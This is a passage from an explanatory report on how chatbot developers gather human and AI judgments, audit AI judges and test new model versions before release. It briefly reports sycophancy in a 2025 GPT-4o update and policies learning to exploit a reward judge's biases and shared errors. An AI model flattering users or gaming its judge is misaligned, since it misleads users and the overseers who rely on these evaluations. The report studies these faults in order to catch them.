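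The NCES kappa thresholds are less suitable for chatbot answers, which have no marking scheme. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if one answer scores 1 point higher than the other, each rater has a 73% chance of preferring it. Two raters then agree only $0.73^2 + 0.27^2 \approx 61\%$ of the time, for a kappa of about 0.21 if the better answer is equally likely to appear on either side. If the gap shrinks to half a point, kappa falls to about 0.06. Agreement therefore tends to fall as a model improves and the gaps between its answers shrink, even if the raters are just as careful. To check the raters themselves, developers should track kappa on the same set of old pairs over time.

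### Why raters disagree

Low agreement may mean that raters are careless, that the instructions are unclear, or that people want different things. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) adds that people often answer questions when they have no real opinion. It cites a 1964 study of political surveys in which many people, asked the same question months apart, gave almost random answers. The researchers accept that raters usually have real preferences when one answer is clearly better, but worry more about questions of harm, politics or emotional support.

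Each cause calls for a different response:

| Cause | What the shop would see | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A rater reverses their own choices, even on easy pairs | Retrain or replace the rater |
| No real opinion | Raters reverse their choices when there is little to choose between | Allow "no preference" and give these labels less weight |
| Unclear instructions | Each rater is consistent, but they read "helpful" differently | Rewrite the instructions |
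| Different values | Raters are consistent and still disagree once the wording is clear | Keep both views, or decide which to follow |

Repeating questions helps identify the first two causes but can't separate the last two. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of raters who take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. Each rater may be perfectly consistent while answering a different question from the others, so the shop would have to ask them for their reasons.

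Removing inconsistent raters can change the result. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the least consistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points out of 100. The errors had therefore leaned in one direction and would not have averaged out. But this doesn't prove that the new verdicts are better, because inconsistent raters may also differ from the rest in background or values.

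### One label for training, three for testing

A developer could reduce noise by having several people judge every pair, but this multiplies the cost. Meta tested whether it was worthwhile. Three raters judged each pair in a sample from user traffic, and Meta trained reward models on different selections of their labels. The results for a model that scores each reply separately, as reported in *CharacterFlywheel*, were:

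| Labels used in training | Accuracy on single labels | Accuracy where all three raters agreed |
|---|---|---|
| None of them | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Only pairs where all three agreed | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All three labels, including conflicts | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One label per pair, picked at random | 60.2% | 71.0% |

For training, one label per pair worked as well as three, because a reward model trains on so many labels that random mistakes largely cancel out. But in testing, the noise hid most of the improvement. Training raised accuracy by about four points on pairs where the raters agreed, but by at most 1.2 points when measured against single labels. A second type of reward model, which takes both replies as input together, gained five to six points on the agreed pairs and about two on single labels.

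A simple calculation shows why. If a fraction $e$ of the test labels are wrong and the model's true accuracy is $a$, its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)a$$

If 30% of labels are wrong, a true gain of 4 points appears as only 1.6. On a test of 1,000 pairs, the standard error from sampling alone is about 1.5 points, so the developer could easily miss the gain. A developer who can collect 1,300 judgments could label 1,000 training pairs once and 100 test pairs three times.

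A test that uses only unanimous pairs leaves out the disputed ones, so a reward model could get worse on them without anyone noticing. Reviewers can also agree by chance, since three people choosing at random between two replies would all agree a quarter of the time. Meta's experiment covered only how engaging a reply was, and *CharacterFlywheel* cautions that factual tasks may need stricter agreement. To train its characters to add images without being asked, Meta kept only examples where reviewers agreed that an image suited the moment and that its description fitted the conversation.

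### Criteria change as people read

Even a careful rater may not know what they want until they have seen some answers. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who build products with language models try to define good output for a simple task, in which a model extracted well-known names from tweets. Five of them changed their criteria as they graded, adding rules when they saw new kinds of mistake and reinterpreting existing rules. Two participants at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but later accepted answers in which most entries were proper nouns. Another, who said "I think it's hard to know until you see it," couldn't decide whether "Nike" was acceptable if the tweet had said "#Nike".

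Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. They conclude that nobody can fully define the criteria before judging outputs. Their study was small and used one short task, but *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found the same thing. Its participants tended to add criteria about formatting and readability after seeing outputs. The paper also raises the question of whether people are discovering what they really care about or just reacting to the examples in front of them.

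The doubt matters for a feedback loop because every new version gives raters new things to react to. If version 8 starts using bullet points, staff may suddenly start caring about them. Before adding a rule, the shop could test it on older answers and a fresh sample, and adopt it only if it helps there too.

One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study twice gave an output a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades, not because it seemed bad. This keeps the data consistent, but a model trained on it would learn from grades that don't reflect what the rater thought of the outputs.

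### Improving the guidelines without losing the old labels

When developers change the rating guidelines, new labels may contradict old ones, but if they never change them, raters go on applying rules known to be wrong.

*CharacterFlywheel* reports that new batches of comparisons didn't reduce the reward models' accuracy on old ones, and credits this to Meta's nearly constant guidelines. That is plausible, but Meta didn't test looser guidelines for comparison. When version 12 overused emojis, Meta made an exception and adjusted the guidelines and the training data for the next three versions. Emoji use then fell to a more normal level.

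A bigger change can make comparison with earlier years impossible. NCES has no cross-year reliability results for its 2008 arts tests because the scoring procedures had changed.

The shop can often avoid this by numbering each version of its guidelines and relabelling only the comparisons that a change affects. Suppose version 5 adds a rule that an answer offering a replacement beats one that only apologises when a wedding present is broken. The shop has 12,000 old comparisons, and a search finds 900 in which at least one answer mentions a replacement. Staff re-judge 100 of these and 100 of the others under the new rule, reversing 35 of the first group and 8 of the second.

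The new rule may not have caused the 8 reversals, since people sometimes change their minds anyway. To check, the shop also has some staff re-judge the second group under guidelines 4. If they also reverse about 8, the shop can keep the other old labels and relabel only the remaining 800 affected comparisons. This takes 1,100 judgments in total instead of 12,000.

For the first month after the guidelines change, the shop should also have a random half of its staff score the fixed set under the new version while the other half uses the old one. The difference between the two halves' scores estimates the effect of the new wording. The change since last month in the scores of staff still using the old wording estimates the drift. If everyone switches at once, the shop can't separate drift from the effect of the new wording.

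### Finding, training and keeping raters

Even perfect guidelines can't keep judgments consistent if the raters keep changing. Many developers get raters through data companies, a process Lambert describes in *Preference Data*. Buyer and supplier first agree on detailed instructions that cover priorities and difficult cases, but buyers still expect to discard more of the data from the early calibration weeks. Discarded batches are expensive, since Lambert's example of a smaller contract costs about $500,000. Experts are harder to get at short notice. Buyers may have to book work in mathematics or coding weeks ahead, so a developer that finds a weakness can't count on having specialists judge it the same week.

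New raters need a test before their labels are used. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes the usual procedure for people who join a project midway. They label a small set of documents that already have reference labels, and the team measures how closely the two sets of labels match. If agreement is too low, the team retrains them or, preferably, clarifies the guidelines. The shop can draw these tests from its fixed set, but it should keep some items back so that newcomers don't learn the answers.

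Explaining to raters why an answer broke a rule can improve their next judgment. But if a project penalises raters who disagree with the majority, they will learn to guess what their colleagues would choose. Kappa, which measures agreement between raters, will then rise even though the labels contain less information.

Undisclosed use of AI has the same effect. A rater paid for each comparison could paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its choice. If several raters used the same chatbot, they would agree with one another and repeat their choices reliably, so they would look like the best raters. The shop would then be training on the chatbot's preferences instead of the human judgment it paid for. It could ask raters to explain their choices briefly, check for implausibly fast work, and include pairs that depend on shop rules a chatbot wouldn't know.

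Poor working conditions might also bias labels in ways that agreement checks miss. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged strain could push many raters' choices in the same direction, such as towards replies that offer quick, intense emotional support. They point out that people who label harmful content may also compare chatbot replies, and could carry the strain into that work.

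A small bias shared by many raters can have a large effect on the trained model. Suppose rested raters choose the warmer of two replies 50% of the time and strained raters choose it 60% of the time. If half the raters are strained, the overall rate is 55%, and buying more labels won't change it. A reward model that learns this preference scores the warmer reply about 0.2 points higher ($\log(0.55/0.45)$). With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the best possible policy would multiply the odds of that reply by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7.4.

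Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose tests of this hypothesis but haven't shown that strain changes preferences, and they note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation. A developer could test the idea cheaply by having raters judge the same pairs at the start and end of a shift, or before and after a week of labelling harmful content. Repeating old pairs once a month would reveal the bias only if conditions had changed since the first judgments.

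### Whose preferences do the raters represent?

Raters can be consistent and still be unrepresentative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research showing that language datasets and models match the views of Western, white, college-educated and younger people more closely than those of others. Small groups are also a concern. Only about 20 people produced most of Anthropic's 2022 data, so a few personal habits could have noticeably influenced it.

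The mix of raters also affects consistency. Suppose 70% of the shop's raters prefer the shorter answer nine times out of ten, while the other 30% prefer it only twice in ten. Together they choose it 69% of the time. If turnover makes the two groups equally large, the figure drops to 55%, although nobody has changed their mind. Results on the fixed set would change, and the shop might wrongly retrain everyone. It can check by looking separately at raters who took part in both months, much as Chen and colleagues followed individual voters.

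If the shop knows which customers want short answers, it can weight the two groups of raters to match its customers, as it does with a skewed sample of conversations. But a single reward model would still learn one average preference, which suits neither group well. If the shop also gave the model information about the customer, the model could learn to score a short answer higher for someone checking a delivery date and a fuller one higher for someone whose wedding present arrived broken. The raters are support staff, who may like answers that close a case quickly, so the shop should sometimes ask customers to judge the same pairs.

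## Which judgments can be left to AI, and which need people?

The shop's five raters can compare about 400 pairs of answers a day. At that pace, they would need about ten years to judge the two million responses in one of Ziegler and colleagues' training runs. Reward models do most of this judging instead, but they need new labels whenever the policy changes, and a week is too long to wait for those labels when the loop retrains every few hours. Developers therefore get some of the labels from an AI judge, a language model that scores or compares responses in place of a person. An AI judge can also apply a new refund rule as soon as someone adds the rule to its instructions, whereas a reward model has to learn it from examples.

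### Three ways to share the work

In the cheapest arrangement, AI labels nearly everything and people audit a sample. AI labels contain mistakes, but they can still be worth having. In a theoretical result from Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CoAct*, $N$ AI labels that are each wrong with probability $\epsilon$ help about as much as

$$N(1-2\epsilon)^2$$

correct ones. If the judge is wrong 20% of the time, 10,000 of its labels are worth 3,600 correct labels. At 40%, they are worth only 400. The formula assumes that the errors are random, so it doesn't cover a consistent bias such as a preference for longer answers.

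Alternatively, people do the labelling and AI checks it for mistakes. Airbnb, for example, used a model to filter its support staff's annotations. Zhao and colleagues did not let the model create labels for missing information, because knowing which policy a case needed took practical experience. Such a filter can catch slips, but it may also discard correct labels when the model is wrong.

The third option is routing, in which AI labels the easy cases and people label the uncertain or consequential ones. Most recent research is about how to find the uncertain ones.

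### Sending uncertain cases to people

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) starts with GPT-4o's preference labels for pairs of responses and trains a reward model on them. It then ranks all the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with the label. Labels that conflict with the pattern in the rest of the data end up near the bottom, where mistakes are most common. The method automatically reverses the lowest-ranked labels and sends the next lowest to people. It trains the next reward model on the AI labels that look most reliable and on the human labels, each repeated several times to give it more weight.

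They tested this on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons and on a set of summaries, with people supplying 6% and 7% of the labels. The table shows how often another AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred the trained model to the model before this training:

| Source of the labels | Assistant conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| All from GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
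| GPT-4o, plus people on pairs chosen by RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All from people | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Routing even worked better than using human labels for everything, perhaps because the method also leaves out noisy labels. When the researchers ran the same procedure without human labels, the reward model's accuracy stayed at about 75% for five rounds.

The savings may be smaller in practice. With 6% human labels, the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy on the assistant conversations, while Anthropic's final reward model reached only 67% to 74% on its helpfulness comparisons, so the labels in this test were probably much easier to predict than raters' usual choices. The responses also came from a fixed dataset, so the experiment tested routing but not a full feedback loop.

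Another way to find uncertain cases is to look for disagreement among several reward models, much as Asghari and colleagues did when choosing pairs. Suppose ten reward models each predict whether answer A will beat answer B. If all ten give A a 50% chance, the answers are probably about equally good, and a person's choice would be close to random. If five models give A a 90% chance and five give it 10%, the average is still 50%, but a human label would show which five were wrong, so routing should favour pairs of this kind.

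Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, built this into a loop. The current policy writes 20 answers to each prompt, and each reward model votes for the best one. If $p_j$ is the share of votes for answer $j$, the disagreement is

$$-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

Disagreement is 0 if the vote is unanimous and 0.69 if it splits evenly between two answers. AERO divides each batch of prompts into high-disagreement and low-disagreement groups, and sends only the high-disagreement group to an outside judge. The reward models label the rest. Their labels train the policy but never the reward models, which would otherwise reinforce their own mistakes.

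With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, AERO used 18,300 outside labels to reach a win rate of 44.4% on AlpacaEval. The closest earlier method needed 27,300 labels for the same result, and ordinary online DPO reached 40.5% with 38,400. This comparison was a single run, but in three runs with a smaller model, AERO also beat a version that randomly chose the same share of prompts to send to the outside judge, so the choice of prompts mattered. The outside judge was a reward model that gave consistent judgments, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with inconsistent raters.

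*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which labels only the most informative pairs and skips the rest, reports matching or beating earlier methods with one-sixth of the data.

Routing should also depend on what a mistake would cost. Suppose the shop's AI judge misjudges 20% of answers about gift wrapping, where a mistake costs $1, and 2% of answers about refunds, where a mistake costs $50. If people always catch the mistake, checking a gift-wrapping answer saves 20 cents on average and checking a refund answer saves $1. The shop should have people check refund answers first, even though the judge is more reliable on them.

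### Errors that every model makes

If people review only the answers that AI judges disagree about, they won't see errors that all the judges share. Suppose most online shops pay refunds within three days, but this shop doesn't. Several AI judges might all accept "three days" as correct, and nobody at the shop would be asked to check it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often this happens. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Each pair also had answers from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority answer as correct. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\phi$, then $k$ judges are worth

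$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

independent ones. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. They were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on about 29 of those. A developer who sent only disputed pairs to people would have missed all 29.

Human checks of preference labels show a similar pattern. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, labels on which three AI judges agreed matched the human consensus 77.4% of the time, compared with 57.9% when the judges split. Disagreement is thus a useful warning, but agreement still leaves many errors. (The sample was only 100 pairs, and people did not reach a consensus on all of them.)

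Passing doubtful cases to a second AI judge helps little. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this in autumn 2026 on nine sets of human judgments. A small, cheap model called Jev judged each case first, and a larger language model took over when Jev was uncertain. This raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the researchers used the human labels to choose the best cut-off for handing cases over. On Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the larger models' verdicts repeated the mistake, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the models' errors were independent. More expensive models and more reasoning didn't solve the problem. The combination still saves money, because the larger models cost at least 16 times as much to run as Jev.

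Choosing judges from different companies isn't a reliable solution either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, a trend that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports.

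Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a more varied panel may still miss the same errors. Suppose two judges accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$. The share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while reducing each judge's error rate to 15% at the original correlation lowers it to 6.8%. In experiments with classifiers that read models' internal activations, pairing different model families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, shared errors rose slightly.

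Some shared errors show up as contradictions. The shop could ask two judges separately whether refunds take more than a week and whether they take a week or less. If both judges say yes to both questions, the shop knows without any human label that they share an error. But if both judges are wrong without contradicting themselves, this test misses the error.

People therefore need to check some cases that look easy. CoAct uses some of its human labels to check confident answers to questions unlike any that people have already verified. After four rounds, one model's accuracy on school mathematics problems had risen from 23.5% to 43.6%, compared with 39.4% under the best rival selection method. CoAct also added AI labels and new questions, so these checks may account for only part of the advantage. It measures confidence by how often the model reaches the same final answer, which suits mathematics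 better than a reply to an upset customer. Auditing a random sample is simpler and requires no assumptions about where the errors are.

### Correcting the AI judge with a small human sample

A random audit also lets the developer correct the AI judge's average. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, explain how it works for AI judges. The AI judge assesses a large sample of $N$ items. People and the AI judge both assess a separate random sample of $n$ items. The corrected estimate is

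$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$$

where $f$ is the AI's verdict and $y$ the person's, each 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In words, take the AI's average on the large sample and add the average gap between people and the AI on the small one.

Suppose the shop compares version 8 of its assistant with version 7. The AI judge gives version 8 a win rate of 58% on 10,000 pairs. On 500 other pairs, people give it 52% and the AI judge gives it 57%. The AI judge's rate is 5 points too high on those 500 pairs, so the corrected win rate is $58 + (52 - 57) = 53\%$.

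The precision of this estimate depends on how often people and the AI judge agree on individual pairs. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a variance formula that leads to the standard error

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{d-g^2}{n}}$$

Here $p$ is the AI's win rate (0.58), $d$ the share of pairs on which people and the AI disagree, and $g$ the gap between their averages (0.05).

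| Method | Standard error | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 500 human labels alone | 2.2 points | 500 |
| Corrected AI judge, 80% agreement | 2.0 points | About 600 |
| Corrected AI judge, 95% agreement | 1.1 points | About 2,100 |

With 80% agreement, 10,000 AI verdicts add only about as much information as 100 extra human labels. The 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 57%, so the shop can't be sure that version 8 is better. With 95% agreement, the interval narrows to 51% to 55%, and the shop can be sure. Giving an unreliable judge less weight would reduce the 2.0 points to about 1.8.

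The correction is needed even when an AI judge usually agrees with people. A judge that agrees with them on 95% of pairs can still overstate version 8's win rate by 5 points if all its mistakes favour that version. Chen and colleagues also tested uncorrected AI judges on real votes from Chatbot Arena, comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. The judges' 90% confidence intervals should have contained the human win rate nine times out of ten, but for some combinations of judge and models they never did. Good correction methods brought the rate close to 90%, but with fewer than 50 human labels per comparison, the intervals were almost 30 points wide.

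Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it assesses, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. In a feedback loop, the model being trained keeps improving, so a judge that once saved many labels may save fewer over time.

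The shop has to choose the audit cases at random. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods of this type assume that earlier results did not influence which cases people judged. The shop can't use its routed cases as the audit. It chose those cases because they were difficult, so the AI judge's errors on them aren't typical. Weighting can't fix this if the easy cases had no chance of being chosen.

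The shop also needs a new audit for each version, because the 5-point correction is specific to the judge's scores for version 8. Version 9 may have different traits that the judge scores higher or lower.

### Known biases, and faults the judge shares with the policy

An early study of AI judges, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), found that most favoured whichever answer came first. They also favoured longer answers, even when a shorter one was clearer or more accurate. Researchers have since found many more biases. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites one project that measured 12 types and another that found judges favour their own outputs and those of related models.

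The usual way to deal with position bias is to ask the judge twice, once with the answers in each order, and record a tie if the verdict changes. However, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) warns that corrections can turn moderate but real differences in quality into ties. If version 8 is slightly clearer than version 7, the shop may conclude that it has made no progress.

A judge's biases do more damage in training than in a single test, because the policy learns to exploit them. A judge from the same model family as the policy is especially risky, since it may share the policy's mistakes and prefer its style. Kim and colleagues used each model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for marking other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more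 accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. In repeated training, such a judge would reward errors it shared with the policy and, once the policy became more accurate than the judge, penalise some of the policy's correct answers.

Many developers fine-tune a smaller model to act as the judge. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) say in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* that such judges can outperform larger general models and better resist common biases. But a judge trained on last year's answers may become outdated, as a reward model does, so the shop should include new answers in its audits.

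### When is the AI judge better than a rater?

AI judges can be useful even if they make mistakes, because human raters make mistakes too. The table uses Rao and Callison-Burch's results for a rough comparison. It shows how often three inexpensive language models from 2026 gave exactly the same grade as the raters' average, and how often a single rater matched the average of the other raters.

| Material | Three AI judges | Single rater |
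|---|---|---|
| Essays by language learners | 14–30% | 51% |
| Single chatbot replies | 58–61% | 64% |
| Whole chatbot conversations | 47–57% | 65% |
| Long answers to questions | 65–72% | 55% |
| Replies in chats about set topics | 59–66% | 62% |
| Replies in chats with an assigned persona | 58–61% | 73% |

The AI judges clearly beat a single rater only on long answers. On those answers, a crude rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer scored 68%, and none of the judges did significantly better. The judges may have done little more than recognise a style that raters liked. The comparison with a single rater also slightly favours the AI judges, because the averages they are scored against include one more rating and so are less noisy.

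The very low scores on essays may partly reflect different standards, because AI judges generally graded more harshly than people. Perplexity's Decider, a model built for this kind of judging, did about as well on the essays as a single rater.

On tasks where people often disagree, an AI judge may agree with a person about as well as another person would. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a Llama model to classify how chatbots respond when users disagree with them. The model's agreement with an expert (kappa 0.52) was close to the agreement between two experts (0.54). This makes AI a reasonable substitute for a second expert on this task, but two judges can agree moderately well and both be wrong.

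A strong model probably also judges a long proof or an unfamiliar program better than an ordinary rater does. A rater who can't follow the reasoning can judge only how convincing it looks. An expert, or a program that runs the tests, may be better still. But only the shop's own people can decide whether to replace a broken wedding present or just apologise. Once they have decided, an AI judge can apply that decision to thousands of answers.

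### Rubrics and AI help for raters

Rubrics are a practical way to pass such decisions on to an AI judge. The shop could ask whether an answer gives the current refund period, mentions a replacement where one is due, and avoids blaming the customer, rather than which answer is more helpful. Yes-or-no questions are often easier to apply than grades, and Rao and Callison-Burch cite earlier work in which such checklists improved agreement. In their own checklist tests on chemistry answers and health advice, the three language models matched the human verdicts 70% to 80% of the time.

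Rubrics often leave out rules that raters follow without thinking. On all seven sets of graded material, AI judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels, and these unwritten rules could be one reason. If the shop's staff ignore small typing errors in a warm reply but the rubric requires "correct English", the AI judge may mark down every such reply. The audit will reveal the gap, and the shop can add the missing rule.

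Examples can also help AI labellers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave its AI labellers the human annotators' guidelines, along with up to eight comparisons that already had labels. It removed the guidelines' sentences about using language models, which suggests that the human annotators could get help from AI.

AI can help people judge better if it saves them work without deciding for them. The shop's system could find the relevant refund rule, highlight the differences between two long answers, or list the factual claims to check. Showing the rater the AI judge's verdict is riskier, because a tired rater may accept it without checking.

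This would be especially harmful in the random audit. In the shop's example, the true gap between people and the AI judge is 5 points. If raters saw the AI's verdict first and adopted it in half the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, the measured gap would shrink to about 2.5 points. The corrected win rate would be 55.5% instead of 53%, and the AI judge would appear more reliable than it is. Raters in the audit should therefore record their own verdict before they see the AI's.

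## How is a new version tested before it replaces the old one?

Even if the shop's raters and its AI judge agree that version 8 of the assistant is slightly better than version 7, it may be worse at something nobody compared, such as refusing to reveal another customer's address. Developers therefore put each new version through a series of checks, usually leaving those that expose real users to it until last.

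| Stage | What the shop does | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Runs version 8 on stored questions and scores the answers by program or AI judge | Known faults |
| Side-by-side comparison | Has raters chat with versions 7 and 8 at once | Whether people prefer the new version |
| Expert trial use | Lets experienced staff use it freely for a day | Faults nobody thought to test for |
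| Safety tests | Tries to get private data, dangerous advice or unauthorised refunds out of it | Harm under attack |
| Small release | Gives it to a random 5% of customers | How real customers behave |
| Full release | Raises the share in steps to 100% | Rare faults and overloaded servers |
| Rollback | Restores version 7 if something goes wrong | Limiting the damage |

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked updates to ChatGPT in May of that year. OpenAI ran each candidate version through stored tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced model designers also talked to it, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Poor results on safety tests could block a release, but those tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It also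 tested whether the most capable models helped with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and put them through red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Finally, a small share of users tried the candidate in an A/B test, and OpenAI looked at their ratings, preferences and usage.

A developer also has to decide what to do when the checks disagree. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the numbers looked good, although some expert testers felt something was off. It then promised to let behaviour and personality problems block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgment and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily), to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

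OpenAI has since narrowed at least one gap. In May, its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process, but by October the company was publishing a score for emotional reliance. This doesn't show that a bad score would stop a release. *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, by a former leader of OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, examines what a sycophancy test would have shown if the company had run one, and whether the later fix worked.

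Meta changed its rules too, after version 12 of its AI characters disappointed. It now treats a very high score from its own reward model as a warning. A new version should win fewer than 65% of the reward model's comparisons with the old one, and ideally about 60%. According to *CharacterFlywheel*, the next three versions stayed within this limit, but the paper's results table lists a win rate of 68.1% for version 14 on users' prompts. Version 14 also achieved the largest gain in breadth of engagement. Exceeding the limit is therefore a better reason to examine a version more closely than to reject it automatically.

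### Why a random reply continues the conversation

In Meta's side-by-side chats, the software continued each conversation with a randomly chosen reply, even if the rater had preferred the other. If it had always used the preferred reply, the result of one turn would have influenced the next. Language models copy the style of earlier turns, so if version 8 won the first turn, it would continue in its own style while version 7 imitated it. A weak model might also look better because it was continuing from the other model's good replies. With a random choice, each model writes about half of the earlier replies, however many turns it wins.

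Meta found evidence of this copying in an experiment that removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so training couldn't reward their use. The average number of emojis in a reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Meta attributes the rise to the model copying emoji use from earlier turns in the prompts.

Because of the random choice, neither model usually conducts a whole conversation. By the fourth turn, there is only a one in four chance that the same model wrote all three earlier replies. This makes it hard to see whether version 8 contradicts itself, repeats a favourite phrase or loses track of a long chat. The shop could also have raters hold some complete conversations with each version.

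Small improvements are also hard to detect in side-by-side tests. A developer needs about 3,100 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 52.5% from an even split. That was the best result of any Meta version against its predecessor. The lowest was 50.2%, which would require about 490,000 comparisons.

### A week with real users

An A/B test can include far more people. Meta runs a week-long test for every model update and for promising changes to its training methods, typically with a random 10% of traffic in each group. The two groups use the product at the same time, so a holiday or a news story affects both. Larger groups would give more precise results but expose more people to a possible mistake.

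Meta's two main measures can move in opposite directions, because breadth is averaged over everyone in the group, while depth is averaged only over those who engaged. Suppose each period is a day and engagement means sending messages. With version 7, 200 of 1,000 users chat on three days each and send 20 messages. Version 8 keeps all of them and attracts 100 more, who chat on one day and send 5 messages, so breadth rises and depth falls.

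| | Version 7 | Version 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who chat at all | 200 | 300 | +50% |
| Total messages | 4,000 | 4,500 | +12.5% |
| Breadth | 8.6% | 10.0% | +17% |
| Depth | 20 | 15 | −25% |

Version 8 has lost nobody and increased total use, yet depth has fallen by a quarter because the average now includes casual users. A version that drove casual users away would raise depth. Random assignment makes the two full groups comparable, but depth is measured only among people who chose to engage, and the new version can change which people do. A developer should therefore read depth alongside breadth and total use. It should also check that more use is a good thing, since a customer who sends the shop's assistant ten messages may be struggling to get an answer.

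Six of Meta's eight post-launch versions improved both measures, and four of those (versions 10, 11, 13 and 14) had statistically significant gains on both. Meta counts seven versions as improving both, but its results table shows a 0.38% fall in breadth for version 8.

### How many users does a test need?

Suppose 30% of a coding assistant's users accept the first suggestion they see, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 31%. The number of users needed in each group is roughly

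$$n = \frac{(z_1+z_2)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two acceptance rates. Setting $z_1 = 1.96$ limits false alarms to 5% when the versions are equally good. Setting $z_2 = 0.84$ gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. Then

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.2100+0.2139)}{0.01^2} \approx 33{,}000$$

If a test puts 10% of users in each group, a product needs about 330,000 users a week to detect a one-point rise within a week. Detecting a half-point rise takes four times as many. A shop with 5,000 customers a week would need 13 weeks to detect a one-point rise, even with every customer in the test.

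These are numbers of people, not suggestions. One programmer may see hundreds of suggestions a week and accept or ignore most of them out of habit. A developer that treats 33,000 suggestions from 300 programmers as 33,000 independent results will be far too confident in its findings. Meta avoids this by calculating one weekly figure per user and then comparing the groups.

A company that updates its model every month or two has time to test each version for a week. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. But a week is too long for a loop that produces a new version every five hours. Testing a week's 33 versions at once wouldn't work either, because each version and the comparison group would get less than 3% of traffic, and the loop needs plenty of data from its newest version.

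The individual updates are also too small to measure. If 33 updates together raise acceptance from 30% to 31%, each adds about 0.03 percentage points. A test would need about 37 million users in each group to detect one update, but only 33,000 to detect the whole week's progress.

It therefore makes more sense to test the update loop as a whole than to test each version. The developer can give one group of users every update, keep another on Monday's version, and compare the two using only the following Monday's results, because earlier in the week the updated versions had hardly changed. Automated tests still have to catch serious faults in individual versions, as they do before each release of Cursor's Composer.

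### False alarms and slow losses

The more tests a developer runs, the more likely it is that a new version will look better by chance. If 33 new versions are all exactly as good as the old one, the probability that at least one looks significantly better is $1-0.975^{33}$, or 57%. Checking ten measures for each version raises this probability further, because each measure is another chance for a lucky result.

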